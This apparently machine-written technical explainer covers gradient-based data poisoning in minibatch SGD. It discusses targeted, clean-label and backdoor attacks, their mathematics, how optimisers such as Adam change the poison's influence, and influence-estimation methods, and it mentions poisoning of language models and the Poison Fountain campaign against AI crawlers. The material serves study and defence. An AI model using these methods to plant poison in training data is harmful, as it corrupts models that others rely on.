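# Gradient-based data poisoning under mini-batch stochastic gradient descent

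## What is data poisoning, and how does a model learn from minibatches?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the examples, someone else trains a model on the resulting data as usual, and the model then makes mistakes that suit the attacker. This is possible because developers gather training data from web pages, users and public datasets, where strangers can contribute. In gradient-based poisoning, the attacker computes the planted examples using the same kind of derivatives used to train the model.

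Data poisoning is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Nelson and colleagues later added words common in legitimate email to spam, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate email. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) then used gradients to compute the poison. Some people now poison data openly. In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, written just after Poison Fountain launched, Landymore (2026) reports that it asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect the code.

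### How a minibatch moves the model

A road-sign classifier receives a photograph of a sign and names the sign. It computes its answer from the pixels and from adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, written θ. A network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million parameters. Training means finding good values for θ.

"Good" needs a measure, and the measure is the loss: a number that is small when the model's answer agrees with the label and large when it does not. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. If the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph labelled "stop", the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6. With N training examples, and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i, training tries to make the average small:

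L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step in the direction opposite the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats this step, and the learning rate η controls the size of each one.

Computing the gradient over all N examples for every move is wasteful. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, give a simple illustration: if a training set consists of ten copies of a smaller one, each full gradient costs ten times as much and contains no new information. Real datasets are seldom that repetitive, but many contain a good deal of near-duplication. Minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random handful S of B examples, the minibatch, for each step:

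θ ← θ − η · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), summing over the examples i in S

The gradient of a uniformly random minibatch is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, meaning that it equals the full gradient on average. Each of the N training examples has a B/N chance of being in a minibatch of size B, and when it is included, it contributes 1/B of its gradient. Its average contribution is therefore (B/N) × (1/B) = 1/N of its gradient, the same as in the full gradient.

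Suppose a model has one parameter and four training examples, whose gradients at some moment are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The full gradient is their average, 4. The six possible minibatches of two have gradients of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5. The three that exceed 4 are those containing the example with gradient 10. None of the six equals 4, but their average does, so the gradient of a randomly chosen minibatch is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. This is still true when some of the examples are poisoned, but the full gradient then includes the poisoned examples.

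In practice, most training code uses a slightly different method. It shuffles the whole training set and works through it in order, and one such pass is called an epoch. Safran and Shamir (2021) explain in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems* that shuffling makes the steps depend on one another, so the gradients are no longer strictly unbiased estimates. If the first minibatch contains two of the four examples, the second must contain the other two. Each example, clean or planted, still has equal weight over a complete epoch because it appears in one minibatch.

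### Targeted, indiscriminate and backdoor attacks

Attackers differ in which mistakes they want the model to make. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates the options with a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs.

An indiscriminate attacker wants the classifier to fail in general. The planted examples shift the boundary between the two classes until many ordinary stop signs fall on the wrong side. The owner will usually notice, because accuracy drops on any clean test. Against deep networks, such attacks have also needed a great deal of access. The clean-label attacks that Cinà and colleagues reviewed alter a large fraction of the training set, and the reviewers left open whether anyone could do serious damage this way under practical conditions. Poison Fountain is an indiscriminate attack because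 it aims to cause general damage.

A targeted attacker picks one test input, the target, and a wrong answer for it, the adversarial label. For example, the target could be a photograph of a stop sign and the adversarial label "speed limit". The attacker doesn't have to alter the photograph. Poisoning barely moves the model's decision boundary except in a small region around the target. The model still classifies every other sign correctly, so the owner's usual accuracy check doesn't reveal the attack.

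Backdoor attacks use a trigger, such as a small sticker. In the simplest version, the attacker pastes the sticker onto some training images and labels them "speed limit". The trained classifier then labels any stop sign with the sticker "speed limit" too, so one attack works on many inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen. However, someone must get the sticker onto the sign when the classifier is in use. *MetaPoison* (2020) distinguishes backdoors from data poisoning proper by this need for access to the model's inputs, while others, including NIST, count backdoors as a form of poisoning.

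A targeted attack is simple if the attacker controls the labels. The attacker adds the target photograph, or several images like it, to the training set with the label "speed limit", and ordinary training teaches the model to give the target that label. But anyone who looks through the data can spot the mislabelled stop sign, and in many settings the attacker doesn't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files but antivirus tools or other outside methods label them.

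This is why researchers are interested in clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example keeps the label a human would give it. The attacker takes correctly labelled photographs of real speed-limit signs and changes the pixels slightly. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) limits these changes with a cap, ε, on the change to any single pixel value. In one of its main experiments, the cap was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. How clean such images look is open to dispute. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) lists "true clean-label attacks" as an open problem because existing work often allowed changes large enough to visibly corrupt the images.

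### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

The difficulty of a clean-label attack depends heavily on whether the victim trains a model from scratch or fine-tunes one. Training from scratch starts from random weights, and the data shape the whole network. Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned from other data. Most of the poisoning literature studies a version of fine-tuning in which the victim keeps the early layers fixed and trains only a final classification layer. The fixed layers act as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers called its features.

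Because the feature extractor is fixed, the attacker can design a poisoned image around features that won't change during training. φ(x) denotes the features of an image x. In an attack called feature collision, the attacker starts with a correctly labelled photograph x of a speed-limit sign and looks for a small change δ that makes φ(x + δ) nearly equal to the features of the target stop sign. The altered picture still looks like a speed-limit sign to a human, but the final layer receives almost the same features as it would for the target. Since the picture is labelled "speed limit", the layer learns to give the target that label too.

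Feature collision tends to fail when the victim trains from scratch. Training changes the feature extractor, so two images that are close together in the feature space of the attacker's network may be far apart in that of the victim's. *MetaPoison* reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from random weights. Both *MetaPoison* and the later *Witches' Brew* take the training process into account instead of relying on one frozen set of features.

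### What the attacker knows and controls

A threat model sets out what the attacker can see and change. The one in *Witches' Brew* is typical for training from scratch. The attacker may alter P of the N training images within the cap ε. The poisoned share, λ = P/N, is usually below 1%. The attacker knows the architecture, meaning the layout of the victim's network, but does not know:

- the random initial weights;
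- the shuffling that decides which examples share a minibatch;
- the augmentation, meaning the random crops, shifts and mirror images that training code applies to pictures as it goes.

The attacker cannot tell which training run will take place, so the poison has to work for many possible runs. The attacker also lacks the victim's weights, and so trains or downloads a surrogate model, computes the poison against it, and relies on the poison also working on the victim's model. According to Cinà and colleagues, most poisoning attacks on models that the attacker cannot inspect work this way.

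Some assumptions in this literature give the attacker a larger advantage than is apparent. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* notes that existing attacks of this type implicitly assume knowledge of the whole training set. Biggio and colleagues stated the same assumption explicitly and called it generally unrealistic, but defended it as a worst case and added that an attacker could use similar data instead. The method of Geiping and colleagues requires only the images the attacker means to alter and one trained model.

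A targeted attacker must also know the target image in advance. That is plausible for a picture file the attacker will later upload, but much less so for a physical sign. A passing car's camera will photograph the sign from a new angle and in different light each time, and an attack tuned to one image may not work on another image of the same object. Cinà and colleagues describe earlier work in which Muñoz-González and colleagues dealt with this by computing their poison on one set of images and testing it on a separate set.

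### The attack as a two-level problem

All of this fits into one mathematical statement. Let F(x; θ) be the model's output for image x, Δᵢ the attacker's change to training image i, x* the target and y_adv the adversarial label. For a single target, the formulation in *Witches' Brew* is:

choose Δ to minimise ℓ(F(x*; θ(Δ)), y_adv)

where θ(Δ) minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The changes Δᵢ are zero for the clean images and stay within ε for the P poisoned ones. In the upper line, the attacker minimises the adversarial loss, which is the loss on the target image paired with the adversarial label. This loss is low when the model confidently classifies this stop sign as a speed limit sign. In the lower line, the victim trains as usual on the data, including the poisoned images. The attacker can lower the adversarial loss only by changing the poisoned images, which changes the parameters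 θ(Δ) that training produces. This is a bilevel optimisation problem. An indiscriminate attacker faces a problem with the same structure, but maximises the loss on clean images instead.

To improve the poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how the trained parameters respond to a small change in a planted example. For some simple models, this response can be calculated directly, as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did for support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as it can, and its trained solution satisfies a known set of equations. As long as the same training points determine the boundary, a tiny movement of one planted point shifts the solution smoothly, and differentiating the equations gives the exact response.

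Their procedure starts by copying a point from the class under attack and flipping its label. It moves the point a short way in the direction that most increases the loss on a separate validation set, updates the machine's solution, and repeats until the loss barely increases. They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they show, a single planted point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than flipping the label alone did. As the procedure altered a "7" labelled as a "1", the bottom of the digit straightened until it began to resemble a "1". The numbers do not carry over to large networks, because these were small, two-class problems in which one point made up about 1% of the data and the attacker chose its label.

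The exact approach does not work for deep networks. Their training loss has no tractable global minimum, so in practice θ(Δ) is the set of parameters at which a particular run of SGD stops. Those parameters depend on the initial weights and the shuffling, neither of which the attacker knows. Even an attacker who knew both would have to trace the effect of each altered pixel back through every training update to compute an exact derivative, then repeat the whole calculation after each adjustment to the poison.

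Attacks on deep networks therefore approximate the poison's effect on the full training run. *MetaPoison* follows this effect through only a couple of training steps and averages over many models at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that with 24 models, this takes about as much computation as 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, though they acknowledge that caching and parallel computing can reduce the burden. Their alternative, gradient matching, needs only the gradients at one fixed setting of the parameters.

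## How does the gradient of a mixed minibatch divide into clean and poisoned parts?

SGD averages the gradients of the examples in a minibatch, so each example makes its own contribution to the step. Suppose that k of the B examples are poisoned. Let g_c be the clean gradient, the average over the B − k clean examples, and g_p the poisoned gradient, the average over the k poisoned ones. The clean examples' gradients add up to (B − k)g_c and those of the poisoned examples to k·g_p. Dividing the total by B gives the minibatch gradient:

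g = (1 − k/B) g_c + (k/B) g_p

In the one-parameter model with gradients 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose the attacker planted the example with gradient 10. A minibatch containing that example and the one with gradient 2 has a poisoned weight of 1/2, so its gradient is ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6. The gradient over the whole training set is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 4, but it would be 2 without the planted example.

This identity is exact for any loss that averages over examples, regardless of how or why someone inserted the poisoned examples. *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) applies it to a whole training set, with λ in place of k/B, to determine which trained models poisoned data can produce. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) applies it to people who coordinate changes to their own data, such as job applicants who all insert the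 same formatting tag into their résumés to influence an automated skills classifier.

The clean part of the gradient in a poisoned run differs from the gradient that an unpoisoned run would have computed. Both the clean and poisoned parts depend on the current parameters, which earlier poisoned steps have already moved. Many image networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each example's internal values by the mean and spread of the whole minibatch, so a poisoned image slightly alters the gradients of the clean images beside it. The gradient is still the sum of two parts, but the clean part now includes some of the attacker's influence. Solanki and colleagues replaced batch normalisation in their image models because it complicates the gradients of individual examples.

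### How many poisoned examples a minibatch contains

The attacker doesn't choose k. If the victim draws the B examples independently, each one is poisoned with probability λ, and k follows a binomial distribution with

mean Bλ, variance Bλ(1 − λ)

Shuffled training draws examples without replacement, which leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by (N − B)/(N − 1). This factor is close to 1 when the minibatch is a small part of the training set. The chance that a minibatch contains no poison is (1 − λ)^B with replacement and slightly lower without it.

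A common test case has N = 50,000, P = 500 and B = 128. These are the numbers in the benchmark by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The poisoned share is 1%, so a minibatch holds 1.28 poisoned images on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The binomial formula gives this distribution:

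| Poisoned images in the minibatch (k) | Fraction of minibatches | Poisoned weight (k/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 35.7% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| 4 or more | 4.0% | 3.1% or more |

More than a quarter of the steps use only clean examples, though earlier poisoned minibatches have already influenced the parameters. With 50 poisoned images instead of 500, about 88% of minibatches would contain none. With 500 poisoned images and minibatches of 1,024, only about one in 30,000 would contain none. The weight on the poisoned gradient averages λ at any minibatch size B, but its variance, λ(1 − λ)/B, shrinks as B grows.

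Some analyses don't use these probabilities. A proof that covers every possible order of the data has to allow for the worst minibatch, so *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) lets the number of poisoned examples in a minibatch be as large as the attacker's budget or the minibatch size, whichever is smaller. In the CIFAR-10 case, this allows all 128 images in a minibatch to be poisoned, although the chance of drawing such a minibatch is below 1 in 10²⁵⁶.

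### The total over an epoch

Each poisoned example appears once per epoch and adds 1/B to the poisoned weight of its minibatch. The poisoned weights over one epoch therefore add up to P/B. For 500 poisoned images and minibatches of 128, the total is 3.9, as if the victim had trained on about four minibatches made entirely of poison, spread in small pieces over 391 steps. (The last minibatch has only 80 images, so each counts for slightly more if the training code keeps it.)

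The poisoned weights add up to P/B per epoch, regardless of the number of clean examples. If the victim collects ten times as many clean images, the poisoned share falls to about 0.1%, but the poisoned weights still add up to 3.9 per epoch. The clean weights add up to about 3,867 instead of 387, and the epoch has ten times as many steps. If the victim trains for a fixed number of steps T rather than a fixed number of epochs, the poisoned weights add up to Tλ on average, which falls as clean data is added.

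### Adding poison and replacing clean examples

An attacker who replaces clean examples leaves the size of the training set unchanged. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of backdoor triggers, did this deliberately so that only the amount of poison varied between experiments. An attacker who adds examples makes the training set larger, and papers on such attacks often state the number of poisoned examples per clean example. If this ratio is r, then

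λ = r/(1 + r) and r = λ/(1 − λ)

Lu and colleagues use this conversion. It hardly matters for small attacks, since adding 3% gives a poisoned share of 2.9%, but it does for large ones. A ratio of 100% means that half the data is poisoned. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) test indiscriminate attacks with ratios of up to 40%, which is a poisoned share of 28.6%.

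The attacker's contribution is also calculated differently when poisoned examples replace clean ones. When an attacker adds poison, the full gradient changes from G_c, the average over all clean examples, to (1 − λ)G_c + λG_p, where G_p is the average over all poisoned examples. The change is λ(G_p − G_c). When an attacker alters existing images, the change is 1/N times the sum, over the altered images, of each one's new gradient minus its old one. Training on a doctored photograph of a speed-limit sign still helps the model recognize speed-limit signs, as training on the original did. The poisoned part of the minibatch gradient includes this ordinary training signal, so it can be much larger than the change the attacker caused.

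Poisoned images can also make up a small share of the dataset but a large share of one class. Schwarzschild and colleagues draw all the poisoned images from a single class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 500 poisoned images are 1% of the data but 10% of that class. They point out that in a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes, poisoning 10% of one class would affect only 0.01% of the data.

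### Why the poisoned weight is not the poison's influence

The weight k/B is a share by count. How much of the step comes from poison also depends on the lengths of the two gradients. Writing ‖g‖ for the length of a gradient, the poisoned share by length is:

(k/B)‖g_p‖ / [(1 − k/B)‖g_c‖ + (k/B)‖g_p‖]

This equals k/B only when the clean and poisoned gradients are equally long, and there are several reasons why they may not be.

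Averaging shortens the clean gradient because the gradients of different clean examples point in different directions and partly cancel. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every example's gradient has length 1 and that the clean ones point in unrelated directions. In a minibatch of 128 with one poisoned example, the 127 clean gradients have a sum of length only about √127, or 11.3, so the poisoned example is 0.8% of the minibatch by count but about 8% by length. Four poisoned examples whose gradients all point the same way are 3% by count and about 26% by length.

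Agreement among the poisoned gradients matters more over many steps. If we hold the parameters fixed for simplicity, 500 agreeing gradients of length 1 add up to a length of 500 over an epoch, while 49,500 unrelated ones add up to only about 222. Real clean gradients are related, because they share the component that lowers the average clean loss. If the average clean gradient is just 1% as long as a typical individual one, this shared component adds up to 495, nearly matching the poisoned total. A single minibatch can exaggerate the poison's lasting influence, since much of the clean gradient's random part cancels over later steps.

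The small weight of the poisoned examples makes it very hard for an attacker to overpower the clean data. Solanki and colleagues, building on earlier work by Hardt and colleagues, give the gradient that a planted group would need. To cancel the clean gradient, the planted gradient must point the opposite way and be (1 − λ)/λ times as long, where λ is the poisoned share. At a share of 1%, that is 99 times as long, and moving the model in a new direction would require a further contribution beyond this.

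The clean gradient also shrinks during training. For the logarithmic loss, the derivative with respect to the model's score for the labelled class is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that class. Its size falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once the model has learned the clean examples, they contribute little to the minibatch gradient, while a poisoned example that the model hasn't yet fitted may still have a large gradient. Hong and colleagues measured this pattern when they retrained a trained network on poisoned data.

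Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, calculate where this leads in a smooth, idealised case. At a minimum of the clean loss the full clean gradient is zero, so only the poisoned part remains. The parameters move until the clean gradient has grown enough to balance it. For small λ, the displacement is approximately

−λ H⁻¹ G_p

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The same poisoned gradient moves the parameters further where the clean loss is flat. The displacement is proportional to λ, but the clean loss rises only in proportion to λ², so a small poisoned share can move the model while costing very little on ordinary data. Real training can depart from this calculation. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on randomly corrupted data, the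 damage followed a non-integer power of λ, which a smooth model of this kind can't produce.

Poisoned examples do not always have a disproportionately large influence on the minibatch gradient. A clean-label poisoned image may be easy for the model to classify, so its gradient soon becomes small. Poisoned gradients can also point in different directions and cancel one another, just as clean ones do.

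### What the optimiser does to the two parts

Plain SGD passes the two parts to the parameters with their weights unchanged. Most training code adds momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients:

v ← μv + g, then θ ← θ − ηv

The momentum buffer v also splits exactly into a clean and a poisoned part, because its update only adds and rescales gradients. With the usual μ of 0.9, which Schwarzschild and colleagues use, a gradient counts fully in its own step, 90% in the next, 81% in the one after, and so on, which adds up to ten times its original weight. Clean and poisoned gradients are weighted in the same way, so momentum doesn't change the balance between them.

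Momentum does change the timing of the poison's effect. In the CIFAR-10 case, 28% of minibatches contain no poison, but the chance of ten such minibatches in a row is about three in a million, so almost every step includes some recent poison. The poisoned weight of a single minibatch has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. Averaging across minibatches with momentum's weights reduces the standard deviation to about 0.2 points.

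Weight decay adds a third term, proportional to the parameters, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. At the benchmark's initial settings, with momentum included, the shrinkage is about 0.02% per step, or 7.5% per epoch if no gradient counteracts it. This weakens what the model learned from both poisoned and clean data, and both kinds of example renew their effect when they return in the next epoch. Weight decay therefore does not inherently favour the clean part, but it may favour one part in practice, for instance if the poison's effect depends on unusually large weights. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that regularisation, which includes weight decay, usually made backdoors less successful but sometimes had no effect or even made them slightly more successful.

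Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, changes the balance. For each parameter separately, it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

θ ← θ − η · m/√v

The running average of gradients, m, splits into clean and poisoned parts, but the running average of squared gradients, v, does not. If a parameter's gradient is a + b, with a from clean data and b from poison, its square is a² + 2ab + b², and the 2ab term depends on both. The clean and poisoned data therefore each affect the scale of the other's update.

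If the poisoned examples have the same constant gradient on two parameters, the poisoned part averages 1% of that gradient on both, but its effect depends on the clean gradients. On the first parameter, the clean gradients are large and fluctuate around zero, so √v stays large and the poison's contribution stays small. On the second, the clean gradient is zero, so m and √v both come from poison alone. The length of the poisoned gradient and the factor 1/B then cancel out, leaving the average of k divided by its root-mean-square, 1.28/1.70, or about 0.75. The parameter moves by about three quarters of the learning rate per step, however short the poisoned gradient is. With a tenth as much poison, the figure falls only to 0.34, whereas under SGD the movement would fall tenfold.

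The same division limits how far a very long gradient can move the parameters. Kingma and Ba calculate that, at Adam's default settings, a sudden large gradient moves a parameter by about 3.2 times the learning rate if its gradient was zero at every earlier step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) bounds any single step at ten times the learning rate at those settings, whatever the sequence of gradients. However, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that Adam continues to apply updates when no new gradient arrives. For one isolated gradient late in training, the updates add up to about 32 times the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's length.

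Adam can amplify poison on parameters that clean data rarely uses, while limiting the damage from huge gradients. There is some evidence for both effects. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) added about 10,000 classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits, so that rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. Poisoned examples are also rare, but the comparison is only suggestive because they didn't test poison, and clean-label poison images share many parameters with the clean images of their class.

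Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, study the limiting case in which the poisoned weight is fixed instead of random, because the attacker adds newly computed images to every minibatch. The attacker sees the model's current parameters and wants to ruin the whole model. At a poisoned weight of 1%, three of four SGD runs on CIFAR-10 diverged. Under Adam, the best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.3%, and at a weight of 20% it was still 62.1%, though training took longer to reach it. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam's normalisation. But when they let the attacker submit arbitrary gradients instead of images, a weight of 1% reduced accuracy to chance under Adam too, so Adam had protected the model only against the gradients that their images could produce.

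For attacks on chosen inputs, neither SGD nor Adam is consistently safer. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but their results are mixed once both optimisers use the same data normalisation and augmentation. Feature collision succeeded in 42% of trials against networks pre-trained with Adam and 51% with SGD. Convex polytope, a related attack that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, succeeded in 37% with Adam and 12% with SGD. In a backdoor experiment, *BackWeak* (2025) found that the optimiser made little difference overall, although Adam generally gave higher success rates on the harder of its two image datasets. Adam's learning rate in that experiment was a hundred times smaller than SGD's to keep the steps comparably small, so the result depends partly on how well that adjustment matched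 the two.

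## How can a small poisoned part change the prediction for one chosen input?

An attacker who wants the model to label one photograph of a stop sign "speed limit" needs training to lower the adversarial loss, written A(θ) from here on. If a training step is small, a first-order expansion gives its effect on A:

A(θ − ηg) − A(θ) ≈ −η ∇A · g

The dot product ∇A · g multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, and the step then lowers the adversarial loss. The minibatch gradient g is the weighted sum of a clean and a poisoned part, so its effect on A also has two parts. With w for the poisoned weight k/B, the change is

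−η [(1 − w) ∇A · g_c + w ∇A · g_p]

Clean photographs of stop signs usually raise A, because they teach the model to call the target a stop sign. Let the clean dot product be −a and the poisoned one b, with a and b both positive. The change is then η[(1 − w)a − wb], and the step lowers the adversarial loss when

w > a/(a + b)

This threshold, the break-even weight, is 50% if the two pulls are equally strong, 10% if the poisoned pull is nine times as strong, and 1% if it is 99 times as strong.

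An attacker who wants to cancel the whole clean gradient with a poisoned share of 1% faces the same factor of 99, which is almost impossible to meet. Moving one target is much easier, because only the part of each gradient that lies along the adversarial gradient counts. Nearly all of the clean gradient concerns other images, and the poison doesn't have to oppose that part. Suppose the clean and poisoned gradients are equally long, but the clean one has an alignment of −0.005 with the adversarial gradient and the poisoned one has an alignment of 0.5. The break-even weight is then 0.005/0.505, or about 1%.

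A factorisation in Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, shows where such alignment can come from. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the dot product of the gradients of examples i and j is

(hᵢ · hⱼ)(dᵢ · dⱼ)

where h is the input to the layer and d is the gradient of the loss at its output. In the final layer of a classifier, h is the image's features and d is the list of predicted probabilities minus the label. For the target paired with "speed limit" and a poisoned photograph that also carries the label "speed limit", dᵢ · dⱼ is never negative. The poisoned pull therefore grows with the similarity of their features, which is why feature collision works on a fixed feature extractor. For a clean stop sign, the second factor is usually negative, so the clean images that resemble the target most tend to pull hardest the other way.

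### A worked example

Logistic regression with two parameters is small enough to calculate by hand. The model computes the score θ · x and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss for an example with label y is log(1 + exp(−yθ · x)), and its gradient is

−σ(−yθ · x) y x, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The factor σ(−yθ · x) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

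The clean data are (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. A model trained on these data assigns the label +1 to the target, (1, 1), and the adversarial label is −1. The poison is (−0.5, 3) with label −1. This label fits the pattern in the clean data, where the label matches the sign of the first coordinate, but the poison also has a large second coordinate, which is 0 in both clean points.

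At parameters (t, 0), the three gradients are

- clean: −σ(−t) (1, 0)
- poisoned: σ(−t/2) (−0.5, 3)
- adversarial: σ(t) (1, 1)

The dot products give a = σ(t)σ(−t) and b = 2.5σ(t)σ(−t/2). In the last column of the table, the target itself, labelled −1, replaces the poison.

| Parameters | Clean pull a | Poisoned pull b | Break-even weight | Break-even weight if the poison is the mislabelled target |
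|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.105 | 0.592 | 15.1% | 6.3% |
| (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0.293 | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| (6, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.118 | 2.0% | 0.1% |

As the model fits the clean data, the clean pull falls by a factor of about 43 between the first row and the last, while the poisoned pull falls only by a factor of five because the model is less confident on the poisoned examples. The attacker therefore needs less poison to move the prediction toward their target in the next step when the model has learned the clean data better.

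But the table describes only the next step, and in this example the attack later fails. The poison lowers the second parameter, which soon makes the model fit the poison as well and shrinks the poison's gradient. The break-even weight rises from 5.7% to 19.7% at (4, −0.5) and to 52% at (4, −1). The target's prediction flips only when the second parameter falls below −4. On the decision boundary, the model fits the poison better than it fits the clean data, so b is less than 2.5 times a and the break-even weight is above 1/3.5, or about 29%. If training starts from any row of the table and takes small steps, a constant poisoned weight below 29% never flips the prediction.

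The mislabelled target avoids this weakness because its gradient stays large until the model gives the wrong answer. The parameters (1, −2) fit both clean examples and the mislabelled target, so training for long enough flips the target's prediction at any constant poisoned weight above zero. A clean-label attacker cannot insert the mislabelled target, but Geiping and colleagues point out that the attacker can still look for permitted images whose gradients resemble the mislabelled target's gradient for as much of the training run as possible.

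### Adding up the steps

Over a whole training run, the first-order changes add up:

A(θ_T) − A(θ₀) ≈ −Σₜ ηₜ ∇A(θₜ) · gₜ

An epoch of training can lower the adversarial loss even if most of its steps raise it. Suppose that the break-even weight in the CIFAR-10 case with 500 poisoned images is 0.9%, and that the gradients stay constant for an epoch. The 63% of minibatches with one poisoned image or none then raise the adversarial loss, but the epoch as a whole lowers it because the average poisoned weight is 1%.

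Geiping and colleagues measured these dot products, scaled to show alignment, while training a ResNet-18, a common image network, with and without poison. Early in training, the average alignment between the adversarial gradient and the minibatch gradient was positive in both runs, so even the clean run lowered the adversarial loss at first. The alignment stayed positive in the poisoned run but later turned negative in the clean one. They also proved that if the alignment lasts and the steps are small enough, training leads to a stationary point of the adversarial loss.

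The sum can also be divided among the training examples, which is the idea behind TracIn, a method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced to find the examples behind a prediction. If training used one example at a time, each drop in the loss on a test input would belong to the example used at that step, and the drops would add up exactly to the total. A minibatch offers no obvious way to divide the exact drop, so TracIn divides the first-order estimate. An example i receives

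(1/B) Σₜ ηₜ ∇A(θₜ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), summing over the steps whose minibatch contains i

Garima and colleagues call an example with a positive total a proponent and one with a negative total an opponent. When the test example is the target with its adversarial label, effective poison examples should be strong proponents.

The TracIn paper tested the first-order estimate on a small network for handwritten digits. Across 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978. The digit experiments used low learning rates and large minibatches to reduce noise, and low learning rates also make the approximation more accurate. Replaying every step is impractical for a large model, so TracIn uses only a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this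 shortcut can make the estimates less accurate. The formula also assumes plain SGD. With momentum or Adam, the change in the parameters no longer follows directly from the current minibatch's gradients, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out for momentum.

Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, answer a different question: how would the finished model change if one training example counted slightly more? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to neural networks. If example i receives a small extra weight ε in the training loss, the change in the adversarial loss at the new minimum is approximately

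−ε ∇A · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This is the first-order dot product with H⁻¹ in the middle, which gives extra weight to flat directions, as in the calculation by Halder and colleagues.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks rarely do. Koh and Liang tested it on a small image network that had not converged, after adding a correction to make H invertible. They removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, continued training, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. Garima and colleagues object that removing one of several near-copies of a training example may change nothing, even though the copies together have a large effect. An attacker who plants hundreds of similar images creates this situation.

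The two methods can also rank training examples differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, compared them on a logistic regression model for pictures of clothing, where they could calculate the reference values accurately. Ranking examples by their effect over one step or five gave almost the same order, but the ranking based on H⁻¹ was nearly uncorrelated with the one-step ranking. Both are valid, because the H⁻¹ ranking describes where training would eventually settle rather than the next few steps.

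### Flipping predictions with altered training images

Koh and Liang also used influence functions to build an attack. They differentiated the influence formula with respect to a training image's pixels to find the direction of change that would raise the loss on a chosen test image. They then moved the pixels slightly in that direction, retrained the model and repeated the process.

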